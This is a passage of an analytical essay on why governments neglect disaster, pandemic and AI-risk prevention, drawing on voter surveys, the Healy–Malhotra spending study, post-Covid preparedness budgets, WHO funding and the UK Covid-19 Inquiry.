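Politicians may not realise how popular prevention is. In a 2022 study, Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor told Americans what their state spent on disasters, and respondents on average wanted about six times as much for both preparedness and relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief on the study, adds that legislators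 respond to what they think voters want. If so, correcting the mistake might bring more money for preparedness. But respondents probably did not think hard about the cost, since they wanted such a large increase for both.

### Advanced AI

By autumn 2026 most Americans told pollsters they were worried about AI. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought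 the pace about right and 8 percent thought it too slow. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

These answers don't all express a fear of extinction. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He could reasonably say that AI was moving too fast without expecting it to kill anyone. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, so a question that offered only stopping or carrying on would miss what most of them wanted. Pollsters collected these figures soon after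 Jacob Coxon and others in the industry issued public warnings, and the worry may fade with the news coverage, as Anthony Downs would have predicted.

As with extinction in general, AI looks much less important when people compare it with other problems. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the economy, health care and the war with Iran ranked highest in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which living costs ranked well ahead of AI. On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to *AP Voter Poll* (PBS News, 2026). Questions that allow only one answer understate people's other concerns, because they don't record that someone ranks AI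 second. Still, these polls would give a politician with limited time reason to talk about prices. AI can also become a local issue. In another poll cited by EconoTimes, 72 percent of people opposed an AI data centre in their own community, but opposition to a nearby building is weak evidence of how people regard a distant catastrophe.

There is little comparable evidence from China. In February 2023, Coleman and colleagues surveyed people there about extinction from any cause, keeping 143 respondents after excluding 59 who failed an attention check. The median estimate of the risk this century was 15 percent, and the median threshold for making prevention the top priority was 40 percent. Neither figure differed significantly from the American one. An online sample this small can't represent China, but the results don't support the idea that only Americans worry about extinction.

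### Answers, money and votes

Surveys may overstate how much people would pay for prevention, because respondents don't have to spend their own money. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' first survey wanted to spend 11 percent of the world's income on reducing the risk of extinction. It is hard to believe people would choose that much if they had to pay their share. The Swedish students offered one hungry child about 50 percent more when the money was imaginary than other students gave when it was real.

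People who tell pollsters they support prevention sometimes vote for it too. Gilens and colleagues found one state-wide poll on a disaster measure that they could compare with the vote. It concerned flood defences in California in 2006, which 60 percent supported in the poll and 64 percent voted for. But those voters were deciding on flood defences alone. In an ordinary election they choose between candidates who differ on dozens of issues, and a person can want protection from AI or pandemics without changing their vote because of it. Even voters who would choose a party based on AI may have no reason to prefer one, since Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either major party handles the issue better.

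We can also learn little about free riding from these surveys, because a tax, like the binding votes in the laboratory, removes the need to trust others to pay. The disaster surveys concerned American spending on American disasters, so they can't show whether voters would pay for protection that other countries would benefit from without paying.

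## Budgets and election results: why prevention loses money disputes

Most Americans tell pollsters that preventing disasters matters more than relief afterwards, but they have not voted that way in presidential elections. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared election returns with federal disaster spending in almost every US county. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, even though each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

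### How voters responded to disaster spending

The study covers the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Healy and Malhotra sorted federal programmes into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. For each county, they added up both kinds of spending over the three years before each election. In simplified form, their model is

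vote share of president's party = county + year + *a* × damage + *b* × relief + *c* × preparedness + *d* × previous vote share

The county term accounts for a county's lasting features, such as its usual exposure to storms, and the year term accounts for national conditions, such as a recession. The model therefore tests whether the president's party did unusually well in counties that had received unusually large sums.

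Healy and Malhotra estimate that raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person won the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of a county's vote, or one extra vote for about every $27,000 in relief. They estimate that the same increase in preparedness spending had an effect slightly below zero, and at most a gain of about 0.1 points after allowing for the margin of error. They would therefore very probably have detected a reward for preparedness as large as the one for relief.

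Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, or about $16 to $1. The gap widened over the period:

| Three years before the election of | Relief per person | Preparedness per person | Preparedness per $1 of relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | $0.28 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | $0.14 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | $0.03 |
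| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | $0.05 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | $0.01 |

These figures leave out grants to fire departments, which grew after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and mostly concerned terrorism. Including them raises preparedness spending before the 2004 election to $3.55 per person, which is still five cents for each dollar of relief.

Healy and Malhotra found little sign that impatience explained the difference. Relief in the last year before an election won about as much support as relief over all three years, and voters ignored even preparedness projects that a president started and finished within one term. Who received the money mattered more. Direct payments, mostly to individuals, won votes, while relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won none. Voters may therefore favor relief because some of it is a private benefit, while preparedness is mostly a public good.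 The data can't separate this explanation from a preference for relief itself, because only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals.

### Where the $15 comes from

To estimate what preparedness saves, Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles. After they adjusted for earlier damage and relief, 1 percent more preparedness went with about 0.105 percent less damage. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per election cycle, and preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so the saving per dollar in a single cycle was

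(0.105% of $47.0 billion) ÷ (1% of $670 million) = $49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37

A levee lasts longer than one election cycle, so the estimate also includes savings from later cycles. These savings are discounted at 4 percent a year, and the defences are assumed to lose 6 percent of their value each year, which together reduce the saving by about a third every four years. Successive cycles are then worth about $5.00, $3.40, $2.30 and so on, for a total of about $15.

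The margin of error on the 0.105 percent allows a total from about $3 to $27. Preparedness is a good investment even at the bottom of that range, and the estimate counts only damage to property and crops, not lives saved. But $15 is an average. Governments probably fund the most useful projects first, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge, so an additional dollar would save less. The figure also doesn't apply to pandemics, because the data come from events such as floods, storms and earthquakes.

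### Doubts about the voting result

Counties received 1.8 percent more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote that the president's party had won there at the previous election. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for this, and a different statistical method gave nearly the same result. But they could not adjust for unmeasured influences. For example, a president who sends money to a county may also visit it, and the visit, rather than the money, could win the votes.

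Germany offers better evidence that relief itself wins votes, because the course of the Elbe largely determined which districts needed help. The river flooded weeks before the 2002 election, and the government responded quickly and generously. The political scientists Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller estimated that the response won the governing Social Democrats about 7 percentage points in the affected areas, and that a quarter of the gain lasted until the next election in 2005. In India, Shawn Cole, Healy and Eric Werker found that voters punished ruling parties for bad weather, but less severely when the government responded vigorously. Both studies support the finding that voters reward relief, but neither tests whether they reward preparedness.

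Voters can't reward spending they don't know about, and Healy and Malhotra didn't measure news coverage. When Gilens, Mendelberg and Short told people exactly what imaginary governors had spent, prevention won more support than relief. Short concludes that officials should feel "emboldened" to invest in prevention, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). That would be good advice if an official can make the investment well known, but risky otherwise.

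Voters may also know about a prevention project but be unsure whether it is useful or a waste of money. In 2019 the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty used a formal model to show that this uncertainty can lead voters to reward only relief, even if they care about prevention. They can see that a flooded family needs help, but can't easily judge how high a sea wall needs to be.

Project Impact, a US programme in the late 1990s, did try to make preparedness visible. The Federal Emergency Management Agency gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each and worked directly with local leaders and businesses. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways.

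### The prevention paradox

When prevention succeeds, there is no disaster to show that the money was well spent. People often call this the prevention paradox. (The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, who introduced the phrase in 1981, meant something else: a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person in it.)

Suppose a mayor builds a levee against a flood that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The chance that the flood will come within a four-year term is about 4 percent, so about 96 percent of the time the mayor will face voters having spent the money without a flood. If the flood does come and the levee holds, the streets stay dry, and opponents can say that the water would never have reached them. A rival who cancels the levee has the same 96 percent chance of getting through a term without a flood and looking prudent for having saved the money.

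The Bush administration cancelled Project Impact in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck the Seattle area. Observers later credited the programme with limiting the damage there.

Disasters can make people care about prevention for a while. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent ranked flood protection as their top concern. The drop probably overstates how quickly people lost interest, because the question had changed slightly and repairs were under way. After an earlier disaster, Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government began improving the city's levees and planned to finish in 1978. Officials postponed completion to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina hit in 2005.

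Researchers can partly get around the paradox by comparing many places, as Healy and Malhotra did with their counties. That is much harder for a pandemic, which affects every country at once, and impossible for extinction. Governments can also measure readiness on smaller outbreaks. The Pandemic Fund, a World Bank body that finances preparedness in poorer countries, tracks whether health services detect an outbreak within seven days, report it within one more day and complete the first response within another seven. The fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026) reports that health services met these targets in 52 percent of 31 outbreaks, up from 14 percent in the previous report. The earlier figure covered only a few outbreaks, so it is too soon to call this a trend, but a finance minister can see such results before a catastrophe.

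### Pandemic preparedness before and after Covid-19

US preparedness budgets rose after the anthrax attacks of 2001 and then declined. Trust for America's Health, a public health advocacy group, calculated that the main federal grant for state and local preparedness fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, without adjusting for inflation. Early in the pandemic, Malhotra noted in Good Authority that the White House had also disbanded its global health security team in 2018, but argued that the neglect began long before the Trump administration and that voters had given politicians little reason to end it.

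Covid-19 led to much larger requests. In June 2021 a panel of economic and financial experts convened by the G20 group of large economies called for at least $75 billion in additional international funding over five years, or $15 billion a year. The panel's report, *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age* (G20 High Level Independent Panel, 2021), described this as the "absolute minimum", on top of what countries should spend at home. The panel estimated that a major pandemic would cost government budgets 700 times the yearly $15 billion, or about $10.5 trillion. On that estimate, the international spending would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of such a pandemic by one in 700, or about 0.14 percentage points. If domestic spending is included, the chance would have to fall by one in 300.

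In September 2021 the Biden administration published its own plan, *American Pandemic Preparedness*, which requested $65.3 billion above existing budgets over seven to ten years, including $24.2 billion for vaccines, $11.8 billion for treatments and $3.1 billion for early warning. The plan proposed that one office manage all the money so that somebody would be clearly accountable for it.

The first $15 billion was to come from a large budget bill already before Congress, according to ABC 17 News' *White House releases new plan to better respond to future pandemics*. The bill, Build Back Better, also covered childcare, health insurance and clean energy, so preparedness had to compete with programmes that would bring people visible benefits within a year or two. In *BCHC and Partners Urge Congress to Support $16 billion in Pandemic Preparedness*, the Big Cities Health Coalition and other health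 groups asked the Senate for at least $16 billion. The bill stalled in the Senate, and the smaller Inflation Reduction Act that replaced it in 2022 did not include the pandemic money.

The administration tried again in March 2022 with a budget request that included $40 billion for vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures, according to the White House's *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022). That was nearly as much as the first plan had included for vaccines, treatments and tests combined, but Congress did not provide it. That month, House leaders even dropped about $15.6 billion for the continuing Covid-19 response from a spending bill, after members objected to paying for part of it with aid already promised to their states. The members were arguing about whose money to use, and few of them had to say that the purpose was unimportant.

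Congress did pass reforms that December. *PREVENT Pandemics Act* (Sekar, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, describes them as the first set of wide-ranging legislative changes to preparedness policy since Covid-19 began. But they did not supply the $65.3 billion. Funding authority under the main preparedness law, which dates from 2006, ran out in September 2023. According to Healio's *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic* (2024), 19 Republicans had opposed a vote on renewing it without reforms to rein in public health officials. Preparedness work continued because Congress can keep funding programmes after such a law lapses, but its supporters had to defend it in each annual budget.

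### The Pandemic Fund

The G20 panel had also proposed a global fund that would receive $10 billion a year from countries in agreed shares. Governments instead set up the Pandemic Fund, which relies on voluntary contributions. It started in 2022 with $1.4 billion in pledges, while campaigners put the need at $10.5 billion, according to Devex's *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges*.

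In 2024 the Pandemic Fund sought at least $2 billion more. The United States pledged $667 million, a third of the target, and Germany pledged $54 million, according to Reuters' *Pandemic Fund by World Bank draws over $700 million from US, Germany* (2024). Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target* reported a total of $982 million for that round after a pledging event in Brazil. Contributors other than the United States had therefore offered about $315 million towards the remaining $1.33 billion. This is consistent with free riding, though several of those governments were also short of money.

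By June 2026, 28 contributors had pledged nearly $3 billion to the Pandemic Fund, according to its *For a Resilient World* (2026). That is roughly $0.8 billion a year since the launch, or a twelfth of what the panel had proposed, though the panel's fund would also have paid for research and vaccine supply. Countries had requested more than six times the money available for grants.

The fund puts its portfolio at $11.5 billion, but only $1.4 billion of that is its own grants. Recipient countries are contributing $4.0 billion and international partners $6.1 billion. The fund says its grants "unlocked" this other money, but some of it would probably have gone to health systems anyway, so the $11.5 billion figure probably overstates the grants' effect.

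### The US withdrawal from the WHO

The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates responses to outbreaks, and every country benefits from its warnings whether or not it pays. On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States, the WHO's largest contributor, to leave, and the withdrawal took effect a year later.

The order's complaint about funding was that China contributed nearly 90 percent less than the United States despite having a much larger population. Leclerc (2026), in *World Health Organization at a crossroads*, a briefing for the European Parliament, responds that China's share of mandatory fees was 15.3 percent, compared with 22 percent for the United States. Both comparisons have merit because they count different contributions. When voluntary contributions are included, the United States gave $1.28 billion in 2022–23 and China gave $0.16 billion, about 88 percent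 less. Mandatory fees limit free riding, but they made up less than a fifth of the WHO's budget before 2022.

The withdrawal left the WHO about $1.3 billion short, and its staff shrank by a quarter. Leclerc's figures show that its budget for core work fell 14 percent from the previous two years, and its overall budget fell 9 percent. The 21 percent cut often mentioned in news reports compares the new core budget, $4.2 billion, with the $5.3 billion originally planned for 2026–27. The budget for emergency operations stayed at $1 billion, as it had since 2020–21, so the cuts fell on the continuing work that prepares countries for emergencies. Contributions to the WHO's emergency reserve, which funds quick responses, also fell by more than 30 percent in 2025, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap*.

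Other countries covered some of the loss. In May 2025 they approved a 20 percent increase in mandatory fees, the second in a row, according to Health Policy Watch's *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase As US Exit Squeezes Budget*. eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal* put the increase at $90 million a year, which over a two-year budget replaces about a seventh of the $1.3 billion. That is more than a simple public goods game would predict, since self-interested members would give nothing extra, but it fell far short of replacing the US contribution.

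China also promised $500 million over five years. 林 (2026) reported in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, that there was no public record of a payment seventeen months later. Taiwan has a dispute with Beijing over the WHO, and a missing public record doesn't prove that China paid nothing.

### What governments were cutting in late 2026

Germany became the WHO's largest government contributor after the United States left. Germany's draft budget for 2027 raises total spending by 5.9 percent to €555.4 billion, largely for defence, but cuts a flexible fund for international health by 15.3 percent to €47.3 million. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding*, notes that the proposal came during the fastest-growing Ebola outbreak on record. The cut would save about €8.5 million, or one euro in every 65,000 of planned spending.

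The saving is too small to make much difference to the German budget, but it shows what kind of spending is easy to cut. Germany's mandatory WHO fees would rise slightly, and the pandemic surveillance centre in Berlin would keep its €15 million, after losing half its funding the year before. The cut falls almost entirely on money that Germany can withdraw without breaking an obligation. The health ministry says it can't trace the effect on most projects, because most of its WHO support isn't tied to particular uses. Few cuts would provoke less opposition. Some German legislators objected anyway, and parliament had yet to debate the draft budget when Sassmannshausen wrote.

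In July 2026, US federal health agencies published an estimate that they would need $53.3 billion over three years to prepare for pandemics and other health emergencies, compared with the $20 billion they would get if funding stayed flat, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. But the president's budget for 2027 again proposed deep cuts to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency.

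Congress had rejected similar cuts a year earlier. The president asked to cut about $5 billion from the CDC, while the House proposed cutting $1.8 billion and the Senate $0.1 billion. The agency received $9.2 billion, only $14.5 million less than the year before. Faust (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants to destroy the CDC again*, expected Congress to reject the cuts again. Legislators therefore defend prevention, at least when an established agency already spends the money in their constituents' interest. They have been much less willing to pay for the new capacity that experts requested after Covid-19.

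Even money in an approved budget may go unspent. Faust describes the administration's attempts in 2025 to avoid spending money that Congress had approved, and CIDRAP's *Advocates, lawmakers call for release of congressionally approved global health funds* reports a similar dispute over health programmes abroad.

### Public spending on AI safety

Public spending on AI safety is tiny compared with private spending on AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, has reported a budget of about £66 million a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $91 billion of capital spending for 2025, about a thousand times the institute's annual budget. Much of that money went on data centres and computers for AI, and in February 2026 Alphabet said it expected to spend roughly twice as much that year.

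That ratio is a poor measure of neglect, because testing a model costs far less than building the data centres that run it, and AI companies also pay for safety research. An estimate of what safety bodies could achieve with a larger budget would be more useful, and the G20 panel attempted a similar one for pandemics. Governments can also require companies to pay for independent testing. Safety would then no longer compete with hospitals and pensions for public money, though the companies would have a reason to lobby against the rule.

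## Covid-19 within countries: warnings, preparedness and delay

For years, experts had warned governments that a pandemic would come, though nobody could say when or which virus would cause it. On 31 December 2019, officials in Wuhan, China, reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. Other governments then had a few weeks to respond to a specific disease.

The first warning concerned a slow-moving threat, which a government could have neglected for any of the reasons described so far. Fewer of those reasons can explain a slow response to the second. A government that delayed in February 2020 saw the results by April, usually in the same term of office, so impatience explains little of the delay. Free riding doesn't explain much of it either, since a country that slowed the virus at home mainly protected its own people. The delay is better evidence about whether governments notice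 a danger, believe in it and are able to act. The danger was also far from existential. Estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected, run from about 15 million in the first two years to nearly 30 million by 2024, which is less than 0.4 percent of humanity.

### Warnings and exercises before 2020

In a 2015 talk, Bill Gates said that a virus was more likely than a war to kill over 10 million people in the coming decades. In 2018 the WHO added "Disease X", a placeholder for a pathogen not yet identified, to its list of research priorities. After the West African Ebola epidemic, the World Bank and the WHO set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a group of politicians, agency heads and experts. In September 2019 the board's report *A World at Risk* warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 percent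 of the world economy.

The board also found that governments had carried out poorly, or not at all, many of the recommendations made after the 2009 flu pandemic and the Ebola epidemic. The G7 countries had promised at four meetings to help 76 countries build basic defences against outbreaks, but had not monitored whether they kept the promise. Only a third of countries had the capacities required by the International Health Regulations, a binding treaty. The board called this "a cycle of panic and neglect" and set targets for September 2020. By the end of that month, reported Covid-19 deaths had passed one million.

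Governments had rehearsed for pandemics too. In February 2016 British health officials held Exercise Alice to practise for an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. In October that year nearly a thousand people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe flu pandemic. Its organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for one. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a simulation in which a flu from China killed 586,000 Americans. Participants were unsure which agency was in charge and found that American factories could not quickly make enough protective equipment.

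Running an exercise takes little work compared with fixing the problems it reveals. Most of Cygnus's 22 recommendations were still unfinished when Covid-19 arrived, partly because officials had moved to other work. One of them, Stuart Wainwright, had handled emergencies at the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 12 October 2023* (2023), he spent his last year and a half there preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. That was a reasonable use of his time, since a no-deal exit, unlike a pandemic, had a set date.

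Some countries did prepare. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board credited Nigeria with building an emergency system before Ebola reached it in 2014. It also credited South Korea, which had suffered a serious MERS outbreak in 2015, with containing a possible one in 2018. Taiwan had built its emergency command system after SARS in 2003. An earlier outbreak at home was probably the most persuasive warning for both South Korea and Taiwan.

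### January to March 2020 in three countries

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new virus on 11 January, the authorities sealed off Wuhan on 23 January, and the WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. Governments everywhere could see these events but responded at very different speeds.

| | Taiwan | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case announced | 21 January | 21 January | 31 January |
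| Entry ban on most travellers from China | 6 February | 2 February | None |
| First stay-at-home order | None in 2020 | 19 March (California) | 23 March |
| Reported deaths in 2020, per million people | 0.3 | About 1,000 | About 1,100 |

Taiwanese health officials began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December. The government opened its epidemic command centre on 20 January, a day before the first case, and stopped exports of surgical masks within the week. It linked travel records to health insurance records so that doctors could see which patients had been to affected areas. From 6 February it rationed masks while factories increased production, and it made people arriving from risky places quarantine at home. Taiwan had seven deaths from Covid-19 in 2020, without a national lockdown. Being an island helped, though Britain had the same advantage.

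The United States barred most foreign travellers from China a few days before Taiwan did. But it could not find the cases that had already arrived, because the test kits that the CDC sent to laboratories in early February were faulty, and regulators did not let other laboratories widely use their own tests until 29 February. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official, warned that the virus would spread in American communities and could severely disrupt daily life. President Trump had privately told the journalist Bob Woodward on 7 February that it was deadlier than a bad flu, but on 9 March he was still publicly comparing it to ordinary flu. He declared a national emergency on 13 March and asked Americans to avoid gatherings on 16 March. Ignorance of the danger can't fully explain the delay, since Trump had acknowledged it privately weeks earlier.

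All four of the UK's governments also knew the reasonable worst case, in which the virus would infect up to 80 percent of the population, according to Baroness Hallett's statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*. Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, nevertheless called February 2020 "a lost month". According to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*, the cabinet did not meet during the school holiday, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson chaired no meetings of the emergency committee that month. He first chaired one on 2 March.

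The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) blames the delay partly on misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread, mistaken belief that Britain was well prepared. Officials also had too few tests to see how far the virus had spread. Their attempt to contain it had failed by 12 March, but the scientists advising them did not know this. According to BBC News, the inquiry also found that England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment and preferred to wait for the WHO. This looks like the bystander effect rather than free riding, because Britain could not benefit from another country's admission that containment had failed.

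On 13 March it became clear that there were several times more cases than officials had thought. On 16 March the government advised people to avoid social contact and to isolate if someone in their household was ill, and a week later it ordered them to stay at home. Waiting for better information was extremely harmful in this case, because infections were doubling every three or four days and so roughly quadrupled with each week of delay. Economists point out that such waiting can be sensible, but without more tests it produced little information here.

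### The estimate of 23,000 avoidable deaths

The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and that this would have reduced deaths in England by about 23,000 by 1 July 2020. The figure comes from a model by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London, in which an earlier response cuts deaths in the first wave by 48 percent. A large effect is plausible because, if infections quadruple in a week, an identical response a week earlier begins with a quarter as many.

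The Office for Statistics Regulation made two objections in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* in February 2026. The Inquiry's executive summary said that modelling had "established" the reduction, which no model can do. The summary also attributed the whole effect to the lockdown, although Ferguson confirmed that the model had also moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definite. He noted that the main report used more cautious wording, and that the finding about timing was based on all the evidence rather than on one model.

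The second objection is more important because it concerns what the figure measures. The figure estimates the benefit of a faster response overall, so it can't show how many people would have lived if ministers had issued only the legal order a week sooner. The Inquiry itself thought that earlier voluntary restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

Other critics reject the estimate entirely. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson called it speculation presented as fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) cites a review of many studies, which estimated that lockdowns reduced Covid-19 deaths by just over 3 percent on average, and another study in which countries that acted earlier did not have fewer excess deaths. But the review mainly measured the effect of legal orders beyond that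 of advice and voluntary caution, so it doesn't show how far earlier changes in behaviour of every kind would have reduced deaths. Comparing countries by when they acted can also make early action look useless, because governments with severe outbreaks often acted first. The estimate of 23,000 could be wrong by many thousands, but the argument that delay caused deaths doesn't depend on that figure.

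### The second wave

Unfamiliarity was probably not the main cause of the delay. Most of the British governments did not do much better in autumn 2020, when the virus was no longer new, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. Ministers in England imposed weak restrictions despite warnings, then ordered a second national lockdown on 5 November. The Inquiry thought that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have prevented it. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but waited until 23 October to impose a two-week lockdown. In Northern Ireland, a politically divided executive chose four weeks of restrictions when its advisers wanted six.

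Scotland's government quickly imposed strict local measures, and cases there grew more gradually. By the time the Delta variant appeared in March 2021, all four governments had learned to delay reopening while more people got vaccinated. They took about a year to learn this, and the consequences of each mistake were visible within weeks. Governments would have far fewer chances to learn from their mistakes with a danger whose consequences take decades to appear.

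### Did preparedness scores predict deaths?

The first Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries, not including Taiwan, out of 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*. The average was 40.2, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared* (2019) warned that no country was fully ready.

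The ranking soon looked badly wrong. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found that countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more reported deaths by July 2020 (a correlation of 0.31). A larger study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), covered 177 countries up to September 2021. After adjusting for factors such as age, income and altitude, it found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died.

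Countries with more trust had fewer infections. Bollyky and colleagues estimated that there might have been 13 percent fewer infections worldwide if every country had at least as much trust in government as Denmark, and 40 percent fewer if every country had at least as much trust between people. Both estimates assume that trust caused the difference, which a comparison of countries can't prove. Even so, the larger figure for trust between people fits the laboratory games, in which players gave up more when they expected others to do the same. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* also reports lower mortality in places where social trust was higher.

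Later researchers found a problem with the early comparisons of deaths. Countries with good laboratories and records count more of their dead, and they also tend to have older populations, whom the virus was more likely to kill. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both in 183 countries by calculating

mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group had died at the US rate.

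Countries with higher scores had slightly more excess deaths before the researchers adjusted for age (a correlation of 0.11), but fewer afterwards (−0.39). Allowing for income, a country that scored 20 points higher had a ratio about 0.84 lower, which is large compared with the world average of 1.79. One of the researchers, Jennifer Nuzzo, had helped lead the index's creation, but that doesn't invalidate the method, and the adjustments are sensible.

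The result also depends on which estimates of deaths researchers use. Many countries don't register most deaths, so researchers have to estimate them with models. Ledesma and colleagues used one set of estimates, and when they switched to those of the WHO or *The Economist*, the link disappeared. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided this problem by studying only the 59 countries with complete monthly records and index scores. Higher scores again went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But the scores mostly distinguished richer countries from poorer ones, and when the researchers looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the link was weaker and in most years not statistically significant.

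In Ledesma's study, the index's "risk environment" score remained associated with mortality whichever death estimates the researchers used. This score covers government effectiveness, public confidence in government and social conditions such as inequality. It overlaps with what Bollyky and colleagues measured, so the two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest. The United States had the highest overall score but ranked 30th of 57 high-income countries on risk environment, and 41st on the mortality ratio. Ledesma and colleagues attribute its poor result to states adopting different policies, rules that slowed testing, and mixed messages to the public. A country can have laboratories and stockpiles without a government that will use them promptly, and it is much harder to measure whether a government will do so than to count the facilities and supplies.

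### Vaccines, emergency money and compliance

Once the danger was obvious, governments and the public did things few people would have predicted after years of neglect. New vaccines can take 10 to 20 years to develop and approve, according to Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement*. Britain approved a Covid-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and began vaccinating people six days later. According to a study cited by the Inquiry, vaccination saved nearly half a million lives (Boad, 2026, *Covid-19 vaccine rollout a "success story"*).

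Some of this speed came from earlier preparation. Researchers had studied coronaviruses since SARS, and a team at Oxford had already used its vaccine technology against MERS. In 2017 several governments and foundations had created the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations to finance vaccines against future epidemics. During the pandemic, governments also ordered doses before they knew which vaccines would work, accepting that some of the money might be wasted. The vaccines are therefore evidence that governments can move fast in an emergency, and that at least some of them had paid for prevention beforehand.

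Governments found money for relief just as quickly. On 27 March 2020, two weeks after the US declaration of emergency, President Trump signed a $2.2 trillion relief law. By autumn 2021 the International Monetary Fund counted about $17 trillion in support from governments worldwide, including loans and guarantees. That would pay for more than 1,100 years of the $15 billion a year that the G20 panel wanted for international preparedness. Governments could have afforded the $15 billion, though it might not have prevented the pandemic. They borrowed most of the relief money, which spared voters an immediate tax rise, and recipients could see what they were getting.

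The public was also more cooperative than officials had feared. On 9 March 2020 Whitty warned that people might tire of restrictions if the government introduced them too early. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the "Stay At Home" campaign was effective in getting people to comply once the order came. By June 2022 about 87 percent of people over 12 in Britain had received two vaccine doses, according to Healthcare Management's *Covid vaccine 'an extraordinary feat' but trust must be rebuilt, inquiry finds*.

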